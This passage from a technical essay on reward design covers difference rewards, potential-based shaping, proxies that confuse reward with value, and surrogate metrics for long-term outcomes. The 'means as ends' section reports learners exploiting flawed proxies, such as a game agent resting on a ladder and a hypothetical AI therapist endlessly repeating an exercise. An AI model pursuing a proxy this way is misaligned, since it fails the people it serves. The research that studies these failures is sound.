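The replayed difference reward beat every alternative in all eight pairs of runs. The neural network did no better than the team reward, although it also gave each unit its own feedback. Moghaddasi examined four of these networks and found that they predicted the team's return well but overestimated the size of individual contributions by a factor of 9 to 42. A contribution is a small difference between two large predictions, so a modest error in either can be larger than the contribution itself. The networks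 also learned only from the actions the units took, not from the alternatives.

Even the exact replay covered only one step, so the reward for building a firebreak did not count the fire it stopped later. The rewards in the routing experiments also ignored later effects.

*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) simulates traffic in Ingolstadt, Germany, and Provins, France. Each self-driving car's reward is −(its own travel time + β × the delay it causes to others). Setting β to 0 gives the selfish reward, and setting it to 1 gives the difference reward for total travel time.

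In Ingolstadt, with 40% self-driving cars, selfish routing made human drivers' journeys 1.7% longer than before those cars were introduced. A weight of 0.1 reduced this to 1.1%. The self-driving cars kept their own saving of about 3.7%, and the saving for all traffic rose from 0.5% to 0.9%. But at a weight of 0.2, the gain for all traffic disappeared, and higher weights gave worse results. The effect on human drivers was clear, while the change for all traffic was about as large as the variation between the three repetitions.

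In theory, a weight of 1 should suit total travel time best, because that reward is factored. Poor learnability may explain the result, because the delay is summed over about a thousand vehicles and each car has to learn from it while hundreds of others are changing their routes. An earlier experiment in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) is consistent with this. It used a network with only 22 vehicles, where the best routes for each car were also the best for the system. Selfish cars still averaged 62 to 66 seconds after training, compared with 58 to 59 seconds for cars whose reward included a large weight on delays to all drivers.

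Exact difference rewards also require a lot of computation. The Ingolstadt experiment needed one extra simulation per self-driving car per day, or about 4.1 million in all. Psarou and colleagues reduced the extra simulations by about 40% when they calculated delays only for the 40% of cars whose routes affected traffic most. This kept about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers. When only the most influential 10% of cars had the delay term in their reward, those cars' journeys became 0.2% longer than before, while the selfish cars' journeys became 4.2% shorter, so owners who could choose their car's reward would have little reason to include the delay term.

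Researchers have also applied difference rewards to teams of language models. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write out its reasoning and another to give the final answer. The first model's reward was based on the team's result minus the result when the second model worked alone. The second model had no difference reward, because removing it would leave no answer to score. With one training algorithm, this method raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for all four base models, compared with a team reward. On another set of competition problems, the effect ranged from a loss of 12.5 points to a gain of 15.

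Removing a model also changes what the others read. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Trace Is the State* that this can bias the estimate of the removed model's contribution, and that more samples don't reduce the bias. The bias is the same for every message the model could have written at that point, so it doesn't change which message looks best, but it can distort comparisons between models. They instead replaced one message with an alternative and reran the rest of the conversation. With four reruns per message, the resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a more thorough reference, compared with 0.29 for a neural network trained on the same data. Rerunning the conversation this way requires a complete record of everything that affects later messages.

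### When an equilibrium is not the best outcome

A difference reward can be zero for learners who are useful together. If two crews wet the same cell, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets a reward. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses Shapley values for teams of language models. A Shapley value averages a member's contribution over possible groups of teammates, so members who duplicate each other's work can share the credit.

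Learners can also get stuck when success requires several of them to change at once. Suppose two crews are each putting out a small fire worth 1 point. Together they could put out a large fire worth 10, but one crew alone would achieve nothing there. If either crew moves alone, the system's score falls from 2 to 1 and that crew's difference reward falls from 1 to 0. Both therefore stay where they are, although moving together would raise the score from 2 to 10.

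A team reward has the same problem. It differs from the difference reward only by an amount that the learner can't change, so both rewards have the same equilibria. The best outcome is always an equilibrium, but there may be worse equilibria. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) defines the price of anarchy as the system's score at the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible score. For the two crews, this ratio is 2/10. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) notes that the ratio is the same for team and difference rewards. For a class of resource-sharing problems, it calculates the individual rewards that make the worst equilibrium as good as possible.

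## Rewards for intermediate steps

Difference rewards help identify which of a learner's actions mattered, but only once the system's score changes. If the score changes only at the end of a long task, a learner that starts by acting at random may never reach that point. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a standard algorithm on a small grid world in which the learner has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. With a reward only at the goal, the learner succeeded in 2.3% of attempts by the end of training, compared with 97.6% when it also received rewards for intermediate steps, which a language model wrote and revised.

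In the simulated robot-arm experiments in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026), runs that happened to reach the goal soon found the best policy, but many others never reached it and earned no reward throughout training. To address this problem, designers reward progress toward the goal, a practice known as shaping.

Shaping can also change which policy is best. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), the program learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

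### A bonus for going round in circles

The mistake in the bicycle example can occur with only three positions, A, B and C. A robot starts at A and can move to B, then to C. From C, it can either enter a charging station or return to A. Entering the station gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. The discount factor is 0.99. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for every move that brings the robot closer to the station.

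Going straight to the station now earns 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 × 11 ≈ 12.8. A lap from A to B to C and back to A earns 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, and repeating the lap forever earns 1.99/(1 − 0.99³) ≈ 67. Without the bonus, going to the station earned 9.8 and circling earned nothing.

Giving each bonus only once stops the circling but can still change the best policy. Suppose the station is five steps away by a direct route and ten steps away by a route that passes a landmark after five steps. The designer expects the robot to need the landmark and gives a bonus of 1 for reaching it. The discounted return is 10 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 9.6 for the direct route and 0.96 + 9.14 ≈ 10.1 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

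### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that never changes the best policy. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the robot, let the potentials of A, B and C be 0, 1 and 2, and let the station's be 0.

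| Move | Ordinary bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.99 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.98 |
| C to A | 0 | −2 |
| C to station | 1 | −2 |
| Discounted total for one lap | 1.99 | 0 |

The robot still receives a bonus for each step forward, but it loses everything it gained when it returns to A. Without the γ in the formula, the bonus would be Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and a lap would earn about 0.03, because the penalty for going back comes later than the bonuses and is discounted more.

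The same cancellation happens on any path. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

In the discounted sum of the bonuses, the potential of each state between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, multiplied by the same power of γ, so these terms cancel. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, so over an endless run the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀). Every policy that starts in s₀ gains or loses this same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. The shaped value of an action is Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which shifts the values of all actions in a state equally. Klassen points out that this holds for every policy and not only the best one, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

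The term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't shrink to zero when a task ends, so it could make one ending more rewarding than another. Designers prevent this by giving all final states a potential of zero. The robot therefore loses 2 when it enters the station, and receives 10 − 2 = 8 for that move. Müller and Kudenko keep the potential below the reward for success so that this final reward is always positive.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the environment, any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to designers who have certain kinds of partial knowledge about how actions change the state.

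The bonus helps because it gives the learner a first guess about which states are good. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a learner whose initial Q-values include the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the bonuses. Experience later corrects a bad guess in either case.

The ideal potential is the optimal value function, V∗, and a designer who doesn't know V∗ can approximate it. In one test that Klassen describes, an agent moves on a grid and receives a reward of −1 for each step. An attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a cell eight steps away has a potential of −10.

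However, potential-based shaping preserves the best policies for whatever reward the designer started with. If the podcast app's reward is minutes of listening, a good potential will only help the app learn to maximise minutes sooner. Shaping also can't replace the original reward. If satisfaction in six months never enters the training data, the learner has only the shaping reward, which ranks all policies equally.

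### What happens when the progress estimate is wrong

Müller and Kudenko compared a learned potential with a learned reward. They showed a vision-language model pairs of pictures of a robot arm, asked which picture was closer to the goal, and fitted a function to its answers. They added this function directly to the reward at every step in one version and used it as a potential in the other.

The model's answers were correct between 48% and 75% of the time across seven tasks, while always choosing the first picture would have scored 49.5%. The direct version improved on the unshaped reward in two of the five main tasks but hindered learning a good policy in the other three. Learning was faster with the potential-based version than with the unshaped reward in all five. Even on the two tasks where the labels were no better than chance, the potential-based version did slightly better than no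 shaping.

In a harsher test, the researchers replaced the model with a program that gave the wrong answer every time. The potential then rewarded the arm for moving away from the goal, and early progress was slow. The arm still learned to open the door, because the misleading bonuses cancelled out over each attempt, leaving only the reward for success. A bad potential therefore slows training, which could still be a serious problem on a task where success is very rare.

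The language model in the experiments by Wang and colleagues could write any bonus, so its rewards had no such guarantee. A common failure was what the researchers call reward flooding. Its usual sign is a high shaped reward with a low success rate, which one of their automatic checks is designed to detect. On a task that involved crossing a gap in a field of lava, the model's first attempt at a reward lowered success from 64% to 38%, although results varied widely between runs. On the key-and-door task, revising the reward after short trial runs helped a great deal, but much of the gain seems to come from telling the language model about common failures. When language models were given the same warnings before their first attempt, revision showed no statistically reliable benefit in any of six comparisons across three models and two tasks.

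### Potentials that change during training

Müller and Kudenko updated their potential throughout training as new labels came in, whereas the original theorem assumes a fixed one. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out which guarantees survive such updates. The main one comes from a 2012 theorem by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko. If Φₖ is the potential at step k, the bonus has to be

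γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Suppose the designer raises the potential of C from 2 to 5 while the robot is moving from B to C. The reward for arriving at C must be based on 5, because 5 will be subtracted when the robot leaves. The potentials then cancel in the sum as before, and the best policies stay the same. The potentials must also be bounded if the task never ends, and if it does end, the final potential must be fixed, usually at zero.

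Many learning algorithms store past steps and train on them repeatedly. This makes it easy to update the potential of the state the robot entered but keep the old potential of the state it left, in which case the terms no longer cancel. Müller and Kudenko recompute both terms with the latest potential. Bahrpeyma explains that the bonus then has the correct form at each moment, but that the learner faces a series of slightly different problems, and the theorem doesn't show that it will learn well from them.

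The guarantee is also weaker if the potential depends on the learner's own value estimates or memory. It then applies to a larger problem whose state includes those quantities, and doesn't ensure that the best policies for the original problem stay the same.

Some newer methods preserve the best policies without using an ordinary potential. One adds bonuses and then subtracts them all before the episode ends, so it works only for tasks that end. Another corrects the bonus at each step using the learner's estimates of the original reward and the bonus still to come. Its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy. Bahrpeyma also describes a 2025 result for potentials that depend on the learner's whole history. If such a potential is bounded and only rises during training, the learner's policy eventually comes arbitrarily close to optimal, but the theorem doesn't specify how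 long this takes.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Designers who ignore these restrictions often reward the learner for being in a promising state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that this can lead to very bad results. Its first example is Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health but an assistant assumes she enjoys them, it will keep serving her vegetables when it could have looked for a healthier ice cream.

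In reinforcement learning, the end is the reward r and the usefulness of a state as a means is its value V∗. Marklund and colleagues judge policies by their average reward per step, so they define V∗(s) as the total reward above the long-run average that the best policy collects from s onwards. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV∗

for some positive number c, some constant k and some β above 0 and at most 1. Multiplying a reward by c or adding k to it doesn't change which policy is best, so β alone measures the degree of conflation. At β = 0.1, the proxy is nine parts reward and one part value.

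Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

- State 1 is the common state, with a reward of 0. Moving succeeds only with a small probability ε and leads to state 2.
- State 2 is the means, with a reward of −1. Moving always leads to state 3.
- State 3 is the end, with a large reward M. The next step always leads back to state 1.

A learner can stay in state 1 or state 2 indefinitely. A learner that always moves spends a share 1/(1 + 2ε) of its time in state 1 and ε/(1 + 2ε) in each of the other two states, so its average reward is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). This is the best possible average when M is above 1. The worst is −1, which the learner gets by staying in state 2.

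Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it pays M/20 in state 2. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the averages are:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.186 | 0.206 |
| Stay in state 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in state 2 | −1 | 1 |

The best policy under the proxy is the worst one under the true reward. The proxy still gives 20 times as much reward for the end as for the means, but the learner can collect the smaller reward at every step and the larger one only about once in a hundred steps. Here V∗ is 18.6 higher in state 2 than in state 1, and the proxy has a β of about 0.10.

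The result also depends on how long the learner has to wait in state 1. At ε = 1/15, always moving earns an average proxy reward of 21/17 ≈ 1.24, more than the 1 from staying in state 2, so the same proxy still produces the right behaviour. The proxy fails only when ε is below 1/19.

Theorem 1 in the paper generalises the example. Suppose the proxy's degree of conflation is at least some β∗ above zero, however small. Then for large enough M and small enough ε, every policy that maximises the proxy has an average true reward of −1. The proof rests on a comparison between staying in state 2 and always moving. Staying wins under the proxy if

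r̂(2) > [r̂(1) + εr̂(3)]/(1 + ε)

Since state 2 is one move away from a reward of M, its value exceeds that of state 1 by nearly M. When M is large, even a small share of this value outweighs the loss of 1, and when ε is small, the reward for state 3 does not make up the difference. As a rough rule, the proxy fails when β exceeds 1/M + ε. For M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the exact threshold is about 0.061. The proof uses the stricter conditions ε < β∗/3 and M > 9/β∗², which for β∗ = 0.1 require ε below 0.033 and M above 900. These conditions are sufficient, but the table shows that they are not necessary.

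### How preference learning can return the value function

A designer might make this mistake even without writing a reward by hand. Marklund and colleagues assume that raters judge a segment of behaviour by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. The standard method for learning from preferences assumes that raters count only the rewards. Suppose every comparison shows two single moves from the same state s₀, one to state x and the other to y.

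1. The rater prefers the move to x with probability logistic([r(s₀) + V∗(x)] − [r(s₀) + V∗(y)]). The reward for s₀ cancels, which leaves logistic(V∗(x) − V∗(y)).
2. The standard method predicts logistic([r̂(s₀) + r̂(x)] − [r̂(s₀) + r̂(y)]), or logistic(r̂(x) − r̂(y)).
3. With unlimited data, the best fit makes the two probabilities equal. The logistic function never gives the same output for two different inputs, so r̂(x) − r̂(y) = V∗(x) − V∗(y).
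4. If a chain of comparisons connects every pair of states, the same equation holds for all of them. The learned reward is therefore V∗ plus a constant, which is complete conflation, or β = 1.

In the three-state example, maximising this learned reward gives an average true reward of −1 for any ε below 1, if M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). At ε = 0.01, this threshold is only about 1.01. More data doesn't help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data. With longer segments, the method recovers a mixture of reward and value.

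The comparisons are not at fault, because both moves in each pair start from the same state s, so the comparisons fit equally well whether the rater scores a move to s′ by V∗(s′) or by V∗(s′) − V∗(s). Using V∗(s′) as the reward gives the learner a reward at every step for staying in state 2, while the difference gives it none. Adding the difference to the true reward would be potential-based shaping, and the sum would equal the optimal advantage, up to a constant. This is why Knox and colleagues could treat preference data as safe for a learner that picks the highest-scoring action.

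### Stuck at the top of a ladder

Marklund and colleagues expect trouble in environments where states with a high reward are hard to revisit and states with a high value but a low reward are easy to revisit. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge has both features. In a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, a program trained on a learned reward had to use a ladder to reach a key that it needed to complete the level. Completing the level ended the game, so the program could do it only once, but it could stand on the top rung indefinitely. It stayed there because the learned reward function rewarded it for doing so.

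The other examples are hypothetical. One is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute and build up from there. A reward function learned from therapists' choices might give reward for each short success, and the system would receive no more reward from a patient who was cured and left. The policy with the highest proxy reward might then repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely. A responsible company would notice this and fix it, but the system might then repeat some other intermediate step.

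Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They also think their definition is too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V∗. The game shows that something similar happens in practice, but not how often. They note that the outcome in the game was harmless.

### How experts write rewards by trial and error

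Booth, Knox and colleagues (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023) studied how people who know reinforcement learning choose rewards. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. The researchers then gave 30 experts, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train a learner on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The learner could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and the aim was for it to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible. The experts chose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

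Any of the available algorithms could have learned the task from a reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise. All but one of the experts also assigned values to intermediate conditions, and 16 of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task for at least some positions of the food and water. One expert reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The resulting reward gave 0.3 for every step spent hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever.

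83% of the experts described ranking the conditions by how good they were to be in, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Such a ranking is closer to a value function than to a reward, so these experts' approach has much the same flaw as the proxy in the three-state example.

Trial and error also overfitted the rewards to particular algorithms. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked for at least the easier layouts, and retested all of these experts' rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a discarded reward did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One expert's discarded reward scored 138,092 in total over training, compared with 1,031 for the reward the expert submitted. This is a fairly loose test of overfitting, since a discarded reward had to do better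 with only one of the three algorithms.

A larger computer experiment by Booth and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a learner performed on the real task while training with each one. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. One reward that did badly at 0.99 scored at least four times as high at 0.8. When two algorithms are compared on the same reward, the result may therefore mainly reflect which one the designer used while adjusting that reward. These results all come from one simple grid world, where the researchers could measure the true score exactly.

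## Short-term measures that stand in for long-term outcomes

Since shaping can't replace the original reward, a designer needs a substitute for any outcome that arrives years after training. Medical researchers have the same problem in cancer trials, where they often use tumour size in place of survival, which takes too long to measure. A short-term measurement used this way is called a surrogate.

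A single surrogate rarely reflects everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several short-term outcomes into one number, the predicted value of the long-term outcome given the short-term ones. The method has four steps:

1. Collect past records that contain the short-term measures S, the long-term outcome Y and people's background characteristics X.
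2. Fit a model that predicts Y from S and X. Its prediction, E[Y | S, X], is the surrogate index.
3. Run a short experiment that assigns people to the old or the new treatment at random, and measure S.
4. Calculate the index for each person and compare the averages of the two groups.

Athey and colleagues applied this method to a job training programme in California. An index based on employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct measurement. The index can be more precise than the outcome itself because it leaves out later changes in employment that have nothing to do with the programme.

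### What the index assumes

Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, set out three assumptions under which the index gives the right answer.

The experiment must have no confounding, meaning that nothing unrecorded influences both who gets the treatment and their outcomes. Random assignment ensures this. If the podcast app instead showed a new banner mainly to its most enthusiastic listeners, the banner would appear to cause visits that would have happened anyway. Everyone must also have some chance of getting each treatment. If a newspaper never offers a discount to long-standing subscribers, it can't learn from its data how they would respond.

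The second assumption, surrogacy, is that once a person's short-term measures and background are known, the treatment they received must not improve the prediction of their long-term outcome. This fails most simply when part of the treatment's effect on the outcome comes through something the measures don't capture. Suppose the app switches to sensational titles, which add 2 clicks per user. In past data, each extra click predicts 0.5 later visits. But the titles also make users trust the recommendations less, which the app doesn't measure, and this loss of trust reduces later visits by 1.5 per user.

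| | Visits per user |
|---|---|
| Effect predicted by the index: 2 × 0.5 | +1 |
| Effect of lost trust, which the index omits | −1.5 |
| True effect | −0.5 |

A larger experiment would give a more precise estimate, but the estimate would still be wrong. Adding a measure that reflects trust, such as how often people abandon a show in the first minute, could correct the error, but only if trust falls before the experiment ends.

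Surrogacy can also fail when the whole effect passes through the clicks. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of free time, which makes people both use a streaming service more and keep their subscriptions longer. Suppose users with free time click 10 times and later make 8 visits, while busy users click twice and make 4 visits. Each additional click is then associated with half a visit, even if clicks have no effect on visits. In that case, a change that adds 2 clicks for everyone raises the index by 1, but its true effect is zero. A busy user who now clicks 4 times is predicted to make 5 visits but will still make 4.

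The third assumption, comparability, requires the relationship between the short-term measures and the outcome to be the same in the past records as in the experiment. Yang and colleagues describe how a treatment can change this relationship. Reading a certain section of a newspaper predicts loyalty if only devoted subscribers read it, but not once a promotion sends casual readers there. Changing what counts as reading an article would also break the assumption.

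Surrogacy is hard to check, even with long-term data. An analyst might fit a model of the outcome that includes both the surrogate and the treatment, and accept the surrogate if the treatment has no remaining effect. Yang and colleagues warn that this test is invalid if an unmeasured factor, such as free time, affects both the surrogate and the outcome.

### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment raises a surrogate that is correlated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse. Bibaut and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the treatment is randomly assigned and affects the outcome only through the surrogate. In an invented example, half of a service's users are loyal and will stay no matter how much they click. The other half are wavering, and each click they lose lowers their chance of staying by 2 percentage points.

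| | Loyal users | Wavering users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in clicks | +4 | −1 | +1.5 |
| Change in chance of staying (points) | 0 | −2 | −1 |

If loyal users also clicked more in the past data, clicks predict retention. An index that estimates retention from clicks will then be positive for a change that increases clicks, even if that change drives users away.

Bibaut and colleagues propose learning the index from past experiments instead of ordinary records. Random assignment in those experiments changed people's clicks without changing their free time, so later visits show the effect of the extra clicks. The method still requires the new treatment to work similarly to the old ones.

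Most experiments have tiny effects, so chance differences between groups create another bias. If one group happens to contain more people with free time, it will have both more clicks and more visits, and across many experiments these differences look like an effect of clicks on visits. The remedy is to split each group in two and compare the clicks of one half with the visits of the other. The chance differences in the two halves are independent, so any remaining correlation between clicks and visits comes from the experiments' real effects.

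Netflix built a proxy metric from past experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) compared it with the company's previous metric on 123 past tests. The new metric led to better decisions, and Netflix had since computed it for 257 tests. Few companies have enough data to build such a metric. Sigerson and colleagues note that learning an index purely from experiments requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components. The long experiments that are available are also a biased sample, because teams usually stop tests with very large effects early.

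### Choosing actions with the index

A recommender needs to know which action is best for each user, not just whether a change helps on average. Yang and colleagues proved that, under the three assumptions, every policy has the same value on the index as on the true outcome. Surrogacy implies that the expected outcome given S and X doesn't depend on the action. Comparability implies that this expected outcome equals the prediction from past records, which is the index. The index and the true outcome therefore have the same average over people and the short-term results a policy produces.

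Their second proposition follows directly. If the two values agree for every policy, the policy that maximises the index also maximises the long-term outcome.

Choosing the best policy requires less than this. The index only has to identify the better action for each kind of user and each pair of actions, not the size of the difference. Yang and colleagues call this sign preservation. If lost trust from the sensational titles removed only 0.5 visits, the index would still predict +1 when the true effect was +0.5, but the app would be right to use them. If lost trust removed 1.5 visits, the true effect would be -0.5, and the app would lose half a visit per user by following the index. The total loss from using the index is the sum of these losses over the users for whom it picks the wrong action. A wrong choice loses little when two actions are nearly equal, but that is also when a small error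 is enough to reverse their order.

Yang and colleagues tried the method at *The Boston Globe*, which wanted to know which digital subscribers should get a discount. In August 2018, they cut the price for 806 of about 45,000 subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. They used each subscriber's payments and reading over the next six months as surrogates to predict revenue over three years. The resulting policy would give the discount to 21% of subscribers. Using the index, they estimated that it would raise three-year revenue by $40 per subscriber compared with giving no discounts, with a 95% confidence interval of $10 to $75.

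A second experiment in July 2019 covered about 95,000 subscribers and six offers, including a gift card and an email that only thanked the reader. The policy that scored best on the index sent 25% of subscribers only the thank-you email, gave small discounts to about half and made no offer to 23%. Its predicted gain was $30 per subscriber, with an interval of $12 to $50. Yang and colleagues estimated the total benefit of the two experiments at $4–5 million over three years, but this is also a prediction from the index.

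Eighteen months after the first experiment, the researchers could compare policies by actual revenue. Policies learned from an index of two to six months of data earned more revenue than giving no discounts. Policies learned from a one-month index did not, probably because the discount was still running and nobody had yet reacted to the price going back up. Policies that directly maximised revenue over the first one to six months also showed no detectable gain. A discount lowers revenue immediately, and its benefit comes later from people who stay.

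The policy learned from the six-month index earned $8 less per subscriber than one learned from actual 18-month revenue, with an interval from $24 less to $5 more. The data are consistent with no loss, but also with a loss that is large compared with the predicted gains. The evidence that the index beats raw early revenue is stronger than the evidence that it matches 18-month revenue.

### How well short experiments predict longer ones

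The simplest surrogate is the outcome itself, measured early. To predict an effect on daily users after six months, a platform can use the effect after seven days, perhaps multiplied by a fixed factor. The 26 specialists in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues found this method hard to improve on. They also preferred simple surrogates because managers want to know why a number changed, which is hard to explain for an index with dozens of components.

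Early outcomes are a poor guide to long-term ones when the event is rare, such as booking a holiday, or when the outcome can't be measured over a short period. For example, a two-week experiment can't measure how many people use a service each month. Early revenue can also mislead if a platform earns it in ways that drive users away.

The main published evidence comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 variants from 200 tests of personalisation algorithms. They used a measure's values on each of the first 14 days to predict each user's average on that measure over 63 days. The 14-day predictions and the 63-day measurements led to the same conclusion (a significant gain, a significant loss or neither) about 95% of the time.

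This agreement rate overstates the index's accuracy, because about 79% of the two-month results were not significant in either direction, and an index that never found an effect would agree with all of those. The index detected 65% of the variants that had a significant gain after two months. Of the variants that a team following the index would have launched, 79% had a significant gain at two months, and none had a significant loss. The outcome was also an average over all 63 days, so the 14 days used for the prediction made up more than a fifth of it.

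Two-week tests may be worthwhile for Netflix even though they miss a third of the good changes. They would let the company run up to four times as many experiments, and it would need only about 53% more to find the same number of gains. Zhang and colleagues assume that the extra experiments would be cheap and as promising as the current ones.

The specialists thought that effects rarely change sign over time. Besides the YouTube case from the first section, Sigerson and colleagues describe two reversals at Facebook:

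| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking | Impressions about 0.4% higher after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |

A two-week test would have led evaluators to reject the first change and approve the second. Sigerson and colleagues report that reversals are most common with changes to content quality, aggressive game monetization, and pricing.

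An effect can also grow over time without changing sign. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) divided almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora into nine groups and gave each group a different number of adverts for 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to adverts as a one-month experiment would have suggested. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports another Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users, in which the effect on listening took over a year to stabilise, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months. The right length for a test therefore depends on the outcome being measured, even on one platform.

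The 21-month experiment also let analysts test methods that use records without random assignment. They could estimate the effect of adverts by following the same people over time or adjusting for many background characteristics, then compare the estimates with the experimental result. According to Sigerson and colleagues, these estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Any index fitted to such records can have the same problem, and narrow confidence intervals can make it look more reliable than it is, because they reflect random noise but not bias from confounding.

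### Treatments that continue after the test

The discount at the *Globe* lasted eight weeks, so six months of data could plausibly contain most of its effect. But a new ranking algorithm keeps affecting users for as long as it runs. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) shows that for such a change, the surrogate index estimates the effect of a treatment that stops when the surrogates are measured.

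Suppose 98% of an app's users stay from one week to the next, and a permanent change lowers this to 97%. After a one-week test, 97% of the treated group remain, against 98% of the others. The index predicts their future from past records, in which 98% stay each week:

| Share of users left after 26 weeks | With the change | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the index | 0.97 × 0.98²⁵ = 58.5% | 59.1% | −0.6 points |
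| True value | 0.97²⁶ = 45.3% | 59.1% | −13.8 points |

Tran and colleagues instead learn from the experiment itself how the change moves users from one state to the next, and assume that it will keep doing so. In the example, this means applying the 97% again every week. In general, they estimate two Q-functions, one for always using the change and one for never using it. The long-term effect is

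(1 − γ) · E[Q_always(s, change) − Q_never(s, no change)]

where the average is over users' initial states and the factor 1 − γ turns a discounted total into a weighted average per period. The method doesn't need past records or surrogacy. It does need a state that contains everything relevant to a user's future, test data on every kind of user, and a stable effect. If users dislike the change at first and then get used to it, extending the first week's losses will exaggerate the harm.

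A reinforcement learning policy raises a further difficulty because it keeps choosing new actions. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two policies that behave identically until the last step, when one earns a reward of 100 and the other earns nothing. No early measurement can distinguish between them. Ordinary surrogacy requires the first few steps to determine the expected future reward under every possible policy, a condition that is almost never met.

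Nam and colleagues require only that the same short-term results predict the same long-term outcome under the old policy and the new one. Suppose an old treatment works for half of patients and a new one for 70%. If patients who are better after five days have the same prospects under both treatments, and the same is true of those who are not, the share who are better after five days is enough to compare the treatments. Nam and colleagues train a model on full records of the old policy to predict the total reward from the first few steps, then apply it to short runs of the new policy.

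They tested this in simulators of HIV treatment and of intensive care for sepsis, with 500 short runs of each new policy. They report accurate predictions after 10% of the full length, but in one of the simulators the error was about as large as the difference between the two policies. Which simulator depends on how the reported errors are read. The errors are labelled as mean squared errors, but several simple methods in the HIV simulator have an error of about 404, almost exactly the new policy's value of 404.9. That would make sense if the errors were absolute and those methods predicted roughly zero. If the errors are absolute, the new method was wrong by 51 to 67 on HIV, where the two policies differ by 68. If they are squared, it was typically wrong by 0.17 to 0.2 on sepsis, where the policies differ by 0.17.

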